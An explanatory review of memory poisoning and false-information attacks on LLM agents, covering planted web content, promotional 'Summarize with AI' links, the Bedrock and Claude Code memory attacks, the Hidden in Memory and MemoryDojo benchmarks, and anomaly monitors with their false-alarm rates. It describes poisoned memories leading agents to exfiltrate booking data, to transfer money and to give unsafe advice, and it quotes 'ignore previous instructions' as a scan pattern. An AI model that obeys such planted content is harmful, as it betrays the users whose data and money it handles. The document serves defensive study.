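# Memory poisoning and false information in LLM agents, and detecting them by departures from expected behaviour

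## How outside content reaches an agent's reasoning, and what a behaviour monitor watches

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model (LLM) in a loop. The model reads text, calls a tool such as a web search or an email client, reads the result, and repeats until the task is complete. Many agents also keep notes from one task to the next. Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content into those notes, or into a document collection the agent consults, so that the agent later acts on it as established knowledge. Anyone who can edit a web page, send an email or tamper with a tool's output may be able to do this without access to the agent itself.

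Defenders can inspect text as it enters the system. They can also monitor the system's behaviour and raise an alarm when it differs from a description of normal behaviour. This kind of monitoring predates language models by decades. How well it works for agents depends on how they read, store and reuse text.

### From a web page to a decision a month later

For example, a small manufacturer might use an LLM agent for purchasing. In March an employee asks it to compare prices for bearings. The software around the model assembles a context, which is all the text the model sees at one step. This context contains the operator's standing instructions, the employee's request and a list of available tools. The model requests a web search. The software runs the search and adds the results to the context, which the model reads to choose its next step. One page the agent opens gives a false order address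 for a supplier the firm has used for years. When the agent finishes the comparison, the session (one task or conversation) ends and the software clears the context.

Without a memory, the agent would lose the false address at that point. But this agent has a long-term memory, which it writes to and reads from across sessions, and it saves a note that the supplier takes orders at the new address. In April a different employee asks for another batch of bearings. The software searches the stored notes, finds the one about the supplier, and puts it into the context next to the request. The agent sends the order, with the firm's account details, to a stranger. By then the web page may be gone, and nobody involved in April has read anything suspicious.

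*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes the memory part of this cycle as two operations. After each session, an update operation takes the old memory and the record of the session and produces a new memory. Before the next session, a retrieval operation takes that memory and the new request and returns text, which the software joins to the request before the model starts reasoning. The update operation may extract facts, merge entries or link them, so what survives is often a rewritten version of what the agent read. A claim on a web page can be stored as a fact about a supplier, with no record of its source. *MemSentry* (2026) lists preferences, facts, summaries, task states and handoff notes as kinds of material that agents keep this way. Documents, tool results and notes from other agents can all feed write channels, which are routes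 from the context into the memory store (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

Agents also draw on document stores, which hold collected material such as company files, news or Wikipedia articles. Answering from such a store is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the texts are selected. Encoders turn the question and each stored text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The software scores each text by how similar its vector is to the question's, for example by the cosine of the angle between them, and passes the top few texts to the model. Many agent memories work similarly. The score does not depend on whether a text is true, so a false address for the bearing supplier is as close to a question about that supplier as the right one would be.

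### Commands, false statements and honest mistakes

Work on these attacks began with chatbots that could search the web. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions placed in outside content that a model reads while working for someone else. They also noted that an injection could outlast its session if it ended up in memory. A year later, Zou and colleagues planted five false texts per target question in a database of millions and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that this method works only when the false texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted entries designed to be retrieved only when a request contained a chosen trigger.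 Retrieval succeeded in 82% of cases, and the full attack, through to the intended action, succeeded in 63%.

How long planted content lasts is separate from what form it takes. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices also sent to another address. If an agent without memory acts on the email, it may leak one invoice, and the injection is limited to one session. An agent with memory may store the false preference and apply it to every later invoice, in which case the same email has poisoned its memory store.

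Planted content can contain a command, such as to forward or delete something, or it can assert something untrue. Misinformation injection means supplying false statements so that the agent reasons from them, with or without a command. The purchasing case involved both a poisoned store and a falsehood without a command. The page gave a false address, and the agent reasonably used it.

This matters for defence because the most obvious filter looks for commands. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest scanning retrieved text for imperative phrases and fake section markers, and flagging tool results that turn from data into instructions. These checks are reasonable, but none would flag the supplier's page. Zou and colleagues gave one reason to prefer false texts to injected instructions: instructions can be detected. They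 cited earlier studies in which detectors caught instructions at a high rate with few false alarms. Misinformation can also reach an agent when the user is absent. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes personal agents that check messages in the background, using the same context as the user's conversations. Misinformation can enter that context and shape later behaviour without any explicit malicious instruction.

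Zhang and colleagues describe two hypothetical scenarios. In one, an adversary inserts a falsified medical record into an agent's long-term memory. When a clinician later asks for a dosage, the agent reasons validly from the false record to a dangerous answer. An auditor who checked only the logic would find no error.

The other scenario has no adversary. An agent summarises a meeting and mistakes a sarcastic remark for a formal agreement. It saves the summary to a memory that several agents share, and the others then treat the agreement as a fact in their own tasks. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the general point that one message in a shared space can influence every agent that reads it, whether the message is adversarial or merely wrong. I think a defence that looks for odd behaviour might catch such an error, while one that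 looks for attackers would be little help.

### Describing what is normal

Security researchers were already working on this problem in the 1990s, when they had to protect Unix machines. They could either list the signatures of known attacks or describe normal behaviour and treat departures from it as suspect. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) took the second approach. It used a very simple description of normal behaviour based on system calls, the requests a running program constantly makes to the operating system to open a file, read from it and so on. The researchers recorded which calls followed which within a short sliding window and stored these normal patterns in a database.

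Their worked example uses a trace of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. The window covers the next three calls, so the database records that open can be followed by read one call later and by mmap two and three calls later. It does the same for each later call in the trace. If a new trace has open in fourth place instead of mmap, four of its pairs are missing from the database, such as read followed by open two calls later. A trace of this length can have at most 18 mismatches, so the score is 4/18, or 22%.

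Normal behaviour of the mail program sendmail was compact, as 112 artificial messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries. With the longest window, traces of successful attacks on sendmail and the printing program lpr scored between 0.3% and 5.3%. Normal sendmail scored zero, but the database was built from its own traces, so the experiment gives no real false positive rate. A mail-forwarding loop, caused by a misconfiguration without malicious intent, scored 2.3%, which is higher than some of the attacks, so no single threshold would have caught every attack and let the loop pass.

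An agent's natural counterpart to the system-call record is the trace, the recorded sequence of its steps, such as model calls, tool calls and their results. The monitor's description of normal behaviour is called the baseline, and there are three main ways to get one.

A statistical model of past runs is the approach closest to the 1996 method. It might measure how far a request lies from the cluster of earlier benign requests, or how often one tool follows another. Nobody has to define normal behaviour by hand, but the past runs have to cover it. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour both by exercising a program artificially and by tracing it in live use. If the model keeps learning, an attacker may gradually teach it to treat bad activity as normal.

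Explicit rules avoid that particular risk. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a payment tool that usually handles sums below $1,000, where a far larger request should be blocked. They also recommend letting only privileged workflows write to certain parts of memory. A rule that the purchasing agent may send orders only to addresses in an approved vendor register would stop the April order. Somebody has to write that rule and keep the register up to date, and the agent must not be able to edit the register based on a web page.

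The remaining option is to give another language model a description of the system's job and ask it whether a run fits that description. This model can take meaning into account, and might notice that a supplier's address changed without confirmation from the supplier. It is slower and costs more, and it may have to read the same planted text that misled the agent. To limit the delay, Zhang and colleagues propose running fast deterministic checks on everything and using a language model only for risky or ambiguous cases.

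### What has to hold for a monitor to work

The case for monitoring rests on the expectation that some attacks will get through. Zhang and colleagues argue that operators should treat failures of LLM applications as a normal part of operation. Testing before release covers only the attacks that testers thought of, and guardrails check individual inputs, outputs or action sequences rather than the whole workflow. Poisoned memory fits this argument well because the memory write in March and the order in April can each look fine alone. However, their position paper only proposes what to log and does not measure how much a monitor would catch.

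Whether a monitor catches a given case depends on three conditions:

1. The poison must change something in what the system does.
2. That change must appear in what the monitor records.
3. Harmless runs must seldom show the same change.

A poisoned entry can stay in a store for a long time without affecting the agent's behaviour. The purchasing agent's note has no effect until someone orders bearings. Chen and colleagues designed their triggered entries so that the agent handled ordinary requests normally, with a performance loss below 1%. A behaviour monitor has nothing to detect in those runs, even though the entries could cause harm later. The agent might also retrieve the false note but use the vendor register anyway, in which case the run is poisoned but its outcome is fine.

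In the purchasing case, the agent looks up a supplier, drafts an order and sends it, exactly as in a clean run except for the recipient. A monitor that ignored the arguments of tool calls would record identical sequences for the two runs. Forrest and colleagues similarly ignored the parameter values of system calls, and they acknowledged an equivalent gap in their own method. It would almost certainly miss an intrusion that produces only normal calls, and would probably miss an intruder using someone else's account.

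The software around an agent often retrieves notes from memory without a tool call by the agent. A log of tool calls alone does not record this implicit retrieval. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, finds that users and developers still lack tools to trace which memories a system retrieved and how they influenced its output. Zhang and colleagues propose that operators log every memory write with its author and tag each response with the identifiers of the memory entries behind it. Outsiders usually cannot get such records for closed commercial systems.

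A monitor also has to avoid flagging harmless runs. Suppliers do change their addresses, so a monitor that flags every new recipient will catch the false one along with every legitimate change that month. The Unix work relied on the short-range order of system calls being stable, which was reasonable because most program code is static and makes those calls at fixed places. An agent has no such fixed script and may take different routes through the same task on different days. This makes it harder to set a baseline narrow enough to catch attacks and broad enough to allow ordinary work.

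### Counting catches and false alarms

Call one execution of a task a run. Recall is the share of poisoned runs that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on a third quantity that belongs to the world and not to the monitor, namely how common poisoned runs are. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the share of runs that are poisoned, then

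precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Precision is the number of correct alarms divided by the total number of alarms. A monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of about 95% on a test set where half the runs are poisoned. On 10,000 real runs of which 10 are poisoned, the same monitor would raise 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so its precision would fall below 2%.

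Axelsson worked this through for a small computer installation in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He assumed a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records were intrusive. Even a detector with perfect recall would then need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, precision falls to around 2%. Recall matters much less. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering recall from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from 66% to 58%.

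He acknowledged that he had assumed how often intrusions happen, and different assumptions would change the target. Of the published detectors he compared with the target, two anomaly detectors produced false alarms at least ten times too often. A statistical model of system-call sequences, in the line of work that Forrest's group had begun, came close to the target, but he was wary of generalising from one way of selecting data.

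A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per run. A monitor that checks every step and wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps will raise at least one false alarm in about a third of harmless 40-step runs, if the errors are independent.

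## False memories planted in commercial assistants

Businesses already try to plant entries in the memories of commercial AI assistants, mostly to advertise themselves. Microsoft security researchers described the best-documented case in *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, published in February 2026. They called the practice AI recommendation poisoning and compared it to search-engine manipulation and adware.

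### Buttons that write to memory

Most major assistants let a web address carry a prewritten prompt, which the assistant processes when someone clicks the link. The companies put such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and some sent them by email. The prompt contained instructions to give a summary of the page and then to remember the company as a trusted source or cite it in future. The reader got a summary, and if the assistant followed the rest of the prompt, it also saved a note in the company's favour.

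Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to remember. Microsoft traced the trend to freely available code packages and website plugins, which their makers advertise as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

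These 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or how many later answers changed. It illustrated the method with a made-up website, which then appeared in the assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. The report's story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical, as are its examples about cryptocurrency and children's games. For the 31 real companies, nobody has published what the assistants did differently. Microsoft adds that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours previously reported in its own Copilot.

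The number also depends on where the sample came from. The buttons are on websites, but the sample consists of links sent by email, so it gives little idea of how many sites have such a button. Microsoft recommends that security teams search for links to assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". This search is easy to run and would find the prompts in the report. It would also match a colleague's link with a prompt to summarise a paper and cite the page numbers, and the report gives no false positive rate.

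A prompt inside a link reaches the assistant as the user's own message, which is a problem for two defences. Microsoft lists the separation of user instructions from outside content among its products' protections, but the planted prompt counts as a user instruction. Zhang and colleagues propose logging the author of every memory write, but the log would probably name the user.

### How common the attacks are

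David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, said that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that most of the evidence comes from researchers (O'Flaherty, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, November 2026). This is compatible with Microsoft's findings if "attackers" means criminals, because the companies behind the buttons were using them for marketing.

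Two scans of the public web give a rough idea of how often sites contain instructions aimed at AI systems, although neither measured memory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Checking the matches confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, spread over 285 of 24.8 million hosts. More than half of the matches were false alarms, typically tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

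Many of the confirmed injections were nuisances, such as orders to return random numbers. One template, found on a single host, instructed AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its topic and to trust no other, which is close to what the companies in Microsoft's sample wanted. When Khodayari and colleagues gave injected pages to 13 models, the models complied at most 8% of the time. Compliance was highest among smaller models reading plain text, and fell to about 1% or less when the input kept the page's structure.

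Google scanned the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, search promotion, and attempts to guide AI summaries or keep AI agents away. Attempts at data theft were few and crude. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave only the relative change. Both scans began by searching for known phrases, so neither would find a page that simply states a false address for a supplier.

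Even so, filtering web pages is hard because injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about 8 pages in a million. At that rate, a filter that caught every injection but wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every 8 injections it caught. The rate could be much higher among the pages an agent reads, because attackers will choose pages that it is likely to open.

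### Two demonstrations by researchers

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a complete attack in October 2025. It built a travel assistant on Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents, with the default prompts and without the optional Guardrails filter. The assistant could book trips and read web pages. At the end of each session, Bedrock uses a model to summarise the conversation, then adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

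The summariser reads the conversation and the results of the agent's tool calls, including any web page the agent has fetched. Unit 42 placed invisible text on a page, worded so that the summariser treated part of it as its own instructions. The user saw a normal reply, and the summary then carried the planted instruction into memory under an invented topic heading. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the agent made the booking but also sent the details to an outside server by adding them to a web address that it opened with its page-reading tool.

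Unit 42 describes one example of the attack and reports no success rate. It attributes the problem to prompt injection in general rather than to a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon replied that Guardrails, with its prompt-attack policy, gives effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that this would stop the specific attack but publishes no test with the policy enabled.

Cisco attacked the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more directly. The software-security organisation OWASP refers to the flaw as MemoryTrap in its post *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. Claude Code kept its notes in files on the user's computer and loaded the first 200 lines into the system prompt, which holds the model's basic instructions. In the demonstration, a user asks the agent to set up a code project and agrees when it offers to install the packages the project needs. An installation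 script then overwrites the memory files of every project on the machine.

After that, the agent treated the script's text as established project rules. When the researchers asked where to store an API key, a secret credential for an online service, the agent recommended a source file that the user would share along with the code. It advised against safer methods and gave no warning.

An ordinary program changed the memory files without having to fool the model into saving anything. A log of the agent's own memory writes would therefore have shown nothing unusual, but a check for unexpected changes to the files could have caught it. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which gave them much less authority over the model. This mainly reduces the influence of a poisoned file rather than preventing the poisoning. Anthropic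 said that it intentionally allows scripts running as the user to change memories, and that users are responsible for vetting what they install.

Idan Habler of Cisco uses the case to argue that organisations should govern AI memory as strictly as passwords and identities (Help Net Security, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, 2026). Neither Cisco nor Unit 42 reports any victims.

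### Written, retrieved and used

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measures how often each step of a memory poisoning attack succeeds. The attacker controls one document that the user gives to the assistant, such as a web page or a shared file, but cannot read the memory or take part in later conversations. The attacker tries to make the assistant store a false memory about the user, for example that the user prefers a certain brand or wants all exported files sent to a certain address. The researchers call this sleeper memory poisoning because the entry stays dormant until a later conversation brings it up.

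They measured three rates:

- The injection rate is the share of poisoned documents after which the memory contains an entry with the attacker's intended meaning.
- The retrieval rate is the share of planted entries that the system brings into a later conversation.
- The usage rate is the share of later conversations, among those with the entry in context, in which the assistant's behaviour reflects it.

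The injection tests used 700 pairs, each combining a false memory with a document from one of 15 sources, such as news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs the false memory concerned conversational behaviour, such as preferences and beliefs, and in the other 200 it concerned actions, such as using a tool. The tests covered six models in two arrangements. In one, the assistant decides what to save and calls a memory tool. In the other, a separate memory manager monitors the conversation and saves memories. The wording of the attack had been tuned beforehand on other documents and models.

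The later stages used 400 of the false memories in new conversations that did not include the original document. Half of these conversations were on a topic related to the false memory. These tests were separate from the injection tests, so even a model that had rarely saved the false memories went through a full set.

The headline injection rates, 99.8% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Kimi K2.6, are for behaviour memories planted with the tuned wording when the assistant does its own saving. With a separate memory manager, the rates fall to 75% and 78.8% for behaviour memories, and are 46.5% and 65% for action memories. An earlier attack, which hides the false memory in an invented user review, reached only 4.2% on GPT-5.5 but 62.8% on Kimi when the assistant did its own saving.

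| Model | Written: behaviour | Written: action | Used once retrieved: behaviour | Used once retrieved: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

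The table shows Pulipaka and colleagues' results for assistants that save memories themselves. The usage rates come from conversations on topics related to the planted memory. In these conversations, a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, and it selected the planted one 90% to 98% of the time. On unrelated topics it selected that memory only 3% to 18% of the time, and the assistants seldom acted on the memory even when they received it.

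Multiplying the three rates for behaviour memories gives a rough estimate of the chance that one poisoned document affects a later conversation on a related topic. The result is about 50% for GPT-5.5 and 67% for Kimi K2.6. The study's combined figures range across models from 41% to 73.9% for behaviour memories and from 3% to 66% for action memories. They never exceed 5% on unrelated topics. Some assistants skip the selection step. According to the study, ChatGPT places every stored memory in the context, so a planted entry is always present and only the model's judgement can keep it from affecting the response.

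How often a model saves false memories depends heavily on the software around it. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer when the researchers gave it the document format and memory instructions of a Claude or Gemini assistant, though they reconstructed some of these setups from leaked or inferred prompts. They also tried a selection of attacks that had already worked on the real web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. These results confirm that the problem exists in deployed products, but they are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks already known to work.

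False memories meant for commercial manipulation were among the easiest to plant, and those meant for data theft were among the harder ones. That fits what Microsoft found in actual use, although the reason may be that companies have more to gain from advertising than from stealing.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested defences. A plain instruction not to form memories from outside content left GPT-5.5 with an injection rate of 94.6%. An automatically optimised version of that instruction cut Kimi's rate to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% once the researchers retuned the attack against the defence. They had more success with small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Given one poisoned and one clean document, the better classifiers ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious over 95% of the time. To use such a classifier, an operator would still have to choose an alarm threshold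 and find out how many harmless documents exceed it. The operator would also need access to the model's internals, which customers of closed commercial assistants do not have.

### Scoring a memory before trusting it

Another option is to inspect the entry itself before it is stored, as Syed Hassan Faizan of the security company Forcepoint proposed in 2026. His threat model resembles the purchasing case. His *Beyond Prompt Injection* illustrates it with a travel assistant that reads hidden text on a page about travel disruption and stores a fake company as the official emergency booking provider. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake company.

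Faizan would place a risk engine between the step that extracts memories and the long-term store. It considers where the entry came from and adds points for four other signals:

- 30 points for wording meant to influence future behaviour, such as "from now on"
- 30 points for a contact, domain or vendor that the organisation has not dealt with before
- 40 points for contradicting an existing memory
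- 20 points for a sensitive subject, such as payments or vendor details

The system could then reject a high-scoring entry, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it.

The false supplier address from the purchasing example would score badly on this scale. It is a new contact, concerns a vendor, and contradicts the old address if the agent had stored one, which adds up to 90 points. The method can therefore detect some falsehoods that contain no command. But a supplier that really has moved would also score 90, so someone still has to call and check.

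The result is less clear for promotional links. The word "remember" and an unfamiliar company would add 60 points if the engine receives the original prompt. But a memory system may store only the claim that a company is trustworthy, without the telltale wording. The source check covers web pages, company documents and workplace tools, but has no category for outside text that arrives in the user's own message.

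Faizan includes a short proof-of-concept program with simpler rules. It gives a memory 25 points for each of four word patterns it contains and another 25 if the user has not confirmed it. The agent refuses to use any memory that scores 50 or more. An unconfirmed note that the team's hotel booking starts on Tuesday would reach 50 because it contains the word "booking". Faizan says the code is not meant for production, and he reports no detection or false alarm rates for either version.

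### What a behaviour monitor would record

The Bedrock attack is the easiest of these cases for a behaviour monitor to detect, because a session that should only book a trip also sends a request to an unfamiliar domain. Comparing that domain with the ones the agent normally contacts would expose the attack, as long as the monitor records the address as well as the name of the tool. In the Claude Code case, an ordinary scanner for credentials in source code would find the key if the agent acted on the bad advice.

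A biased recommendation may leave no such mark. Suppose a user asks which cloud provider to choose, and the assistant's memory contains a planted note favouring one company. The assistant may run its usual searches and write a well-argued answer recommending that company. With implicit retrieval, every step of the trace can match a clean one, and only the company named in the final answer differs.

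A monitor that reads the answer still has to decide whether the supplier it names is abnormal. People have favourite suppliers, and memory is meant to give different users different answers. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted memories work best when they resemble useful context, such as a preference or a constraint. The model can then follow the false memory and still appear to do what the user asked.

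In some systems, poisoning is easier to detect when the memory is saved. If the user asked only for a summary and the trace also contains a call to save a memory, a monitor could flag the mismatch. The monitor would need a baseline for how often the assistant saves memories unasked in ordinary use, which none of these studies measured. If a separate process saves memories, the agent's trace contains no such call. In a June follow-up on guarding AI memory, Microsoft (2026) noted that memory events usually happen asynchronously from user interactions, which makes it harder to keep a person involved.

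An operator could also ask the assistant the same question with and without the stored memories and compare the recommendations. A difference would show that memory had affected the answer, but the operator would still need to check whether the user had wanted the stored preference saved.

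## One poisoned tool result followed through five memory systems

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the saving of false memories separately from their later use. Yang and colleagues, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft, ran the whole attack in MemoryDojo, a benchmark they published in November 2026. An agent reads one poisoned tool result and then does up to 59 more tasks while the researchers record where the poisoned content goes. They repeated this with five memory systems, and the results differed a lot between them.

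### A chain of tasks

MemoryDojo has 155 trajectories, each a chain of 3 to 60 tasks. Each task runs in its own session with a fresh context. The 97 different tasks come from *AgentDojo* (2024), an earlier benchmark for prompt injection. They cover workspace tasks (email, calendar and files), travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Typical tasks are creating a calendar event from emails and comparing car rentals. Yang and colleagues replayed the tasks in pairs, and then in full sequence, to ensure that no earlier task made a later one impossible.

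Ninety-three trajectories stay within one domain, and 31 mix domains. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed sequences with a memory that already contains old conversations.

In the first task, the researchers add a short text to the result of one tool call, containing an instruction unrelated to the user's request. In the banking tasks, for example, the attacker wants the agent to transfer $10 to a certain account, and in the travel tasks, to recommend a certain hotel. The agent finishes the task and the memory system saves what it normally would. The researchers add no more poison after that.

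They then measure how far the poison gets:

- Insertion is the share of trajectories in which the memory holds some form of the poison after the session that introduced it.
- Retrieval is the share of later tasks in which the memory system puts the poison into the agent's context.
- Later-task reach is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.
- Reach given retrieval is the same share, counted only among later tasks with the poison in the context.
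- Trajectory-level reach is the share of trajectories in which the agent does what the attacker wanted in at least one later task.

### What each system keeps and what it returns

A-MEM writes each session as a note. The note keeps the original text, and a language model adds keywords, tags and a description (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025, *A-MEM*). The system links related notes and may revise the descriptions of older notes when a new one arrives. In MemoryDojo, A-MEM returns up to five notes per task, including linked ones.

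Graphiti, the engine behind the commercial memory service Zep, also keeps the full text of each session, which it calls an episode. It extracts entities (such as people and companies) from each episode, along with facts that connect them. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) explains that each fact links back to its episode. But according to Zep's *How do you search a Knowledge Graph?*, the standard search returns only facts, and a developer has to request the source text through a separate function. MemoryDojo used a search that returned up to ten facts.

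Letta follows the design in *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), which was borrowed from computer operating systems. A small, fixed-size block of text is always in the context, and everything else sits in searchable outside storage. In the original design, the agent edits and searches its memory through tool calls, but in MemoryDojo a background process did the editing and the surrounding software supplied the memories.

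Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from a session and later searches those facts. If the model finds nothing worth extracting, the system may save nothing.

*Memora* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises facts under stable topics and links each fact to the episode it came from, which can keep the original wording. When the system retrieves a fact, it can follow the link and add the episode to the context.

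### From stored to acted on

The table gives results for trajectories within one domain, with poison that the researchers had not tuned to the memory system. GPT-5.6-Luna served as the agent and also did the memory systems' writing.

| System | Insertion | Retrieval | Reach given retrieval | Later-task reach | Trajectory-level reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
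| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 24.73% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 14.52% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 38.71% |

Later-task reach is the share of later tasks in which the poison is retrieved into the context, multiplied by the share of those in which the agent acts on it. In A-MEM, the poison was retrieved in 89.84% of later tasks and the agent acted on it in 23.39% of those, so reach was 21.02%, allowing for rounding. In Graphiti, the corresponding figures were 33.43% and 23.21%, so reach was 7.76%. Insertion was above 98% in both systems, and the agent was about equally likely to act on the poison once it was retrieved, so almost all of the difference in reach comes from retrieval.

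A-MEM's notes contain the session text, so any search that returns the first note also returns the poison. In addition, 40 of the 93 trajectories have only five tasks, so in those A-MEM never has more than four notes to search, and it can return up to five. A search of such a small memory would be unlikely to miss the poison.

Graphiti stores the poison just as accurately, but its searches usually don't return it. Yang and colleagues looked at one banking trajectory in which the episode contained the poison word for word, but the facts returned by the search did not. The extraction step may well drop an instruction to send money because it is not a relation between two entities.

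This may not help against the false supplier address from the purchasing example. "The supplier takes orders at this address" is the kind of statement Graphiti extracts. Rasmussen and colleagues also write that when a new fact contradicts an old one, the system marks the old one as no longer valid. A planted address could therefore replace the correct one. MemoryDojo plants instructions, so its results do not show how often this would happen.

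Memora's links can bring back poison that the search did not find. In one case, the search returned 12 facts, none of which contained the poison. Memora then added seven linked episodes, including the poisoned one, which it reached through a harmless fact. A filter that checked only the 12 retrieved facts would have missed the poison.

Mem0 is the only system that often failed to save the poison. Yang and colleagues suggest that its extraction step may leave out some of the session's content.

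Letta's agents acted on the poison in 15.30% of later tasks, about twice the share for Graphiti, but in fewer trajectories, so the affected tasks were concentrated in a small number of trajectories. The fixed block probably explains this, because an instruction that gets into it is present in every later session. In one trajectory with tuned poison, the email instruction entered the block in session 1 and was still at the top of the agent's memories before session 20.

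### When the agent copies the poison

Poison can stay in memory in two ways. The original entry may remain in the store, which Yang and colleagues call persistence. Or the agent may retrieve the entry in a later session and the memory system save a record of that session that repeats the poison. They call this propagation. After a few sessions, the memory may contain several entries with the same instruction, only the first of which came from the outside text.

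For each session in which an agent retrieved poison, the researchers checked whether the poisoned entries were originals, copies or both. With the untuned poison, 60% to 82% of these sessions contained only originals, depending on the memory system, while 13% to 32% contained both and 1% to 8% only copies. Copies were most common in A-MEM, where they appeared in about 40% of the sessions with poison.

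Yang and colleagues point out that several entries with the same instruction may make it look like an established rule. They found more copies in the experiments where agents followed the poisoned instruction more often, but this is only a correlation. An agent that follows an instruction produces a session record that mentions it, so following the instruction could also lead to more copies.

Propagation makes a poisoned memory harder to clean up. If an operator deletes the original entry, the copies remain, and they are harder to recognise by their source. A log of memory writes would show that the original entry followed a session with an outside tool result, but a copy may come from a session in which the agent read nothing suspicious except its own memory.

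### Stronger poison and other models

The researchers also tuned the poison to each memory system, which raised both later-task reach and trajectory-level reach in all five. Later-task reach rose from 21% to 44% in A-MEM and from 15% to 46% in Letta, but only from 7.8% to 9.3% in Graphiti.

In Letta, retrieval rose by only about 7 percentage points, while reach given retrieval rose from 24% to 64%, so most of the gain came from agents following the poison more often when they retrieved it. The share of poison retrievals that included at least one copy also rose, by about 22 percentage points on average across the five systems.

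In Graphiti and A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in the first session less often with the tuned poison than with the untuned one. The share of trajectories fell from 23% to 4% in Graphiti and from 25% to 19% in A-MEM. An operator who checked only the session with the poisoned tool result would have seen fewer incidents with the tuned poison, even though more followed later.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, using the same tuned texts. Graphiti had the lowest later-task reach with every model, and A-MEM and Memora were consistently among the more vulnerable systems. The results still depended heavily on the model. With Letta and GLM-5.3-Flash, the poison was in the context for every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of them. With Graphiti and GPT-5.4-mini, the agent followed the poison in half of the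 first sessions but only 0.28% of later tasks.

None of these is a flagship model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Luna as the cheapest model in its series, below Terra and the flagship Sol. OpenAI recommends Luna for high-volume work where cost matters (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* compares it to the earlier "nano" models). The results are relevant because many businesses will run agents on such models, but a stronger model might follow the poisoned content more or less often.

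### A memory that is already full of other things

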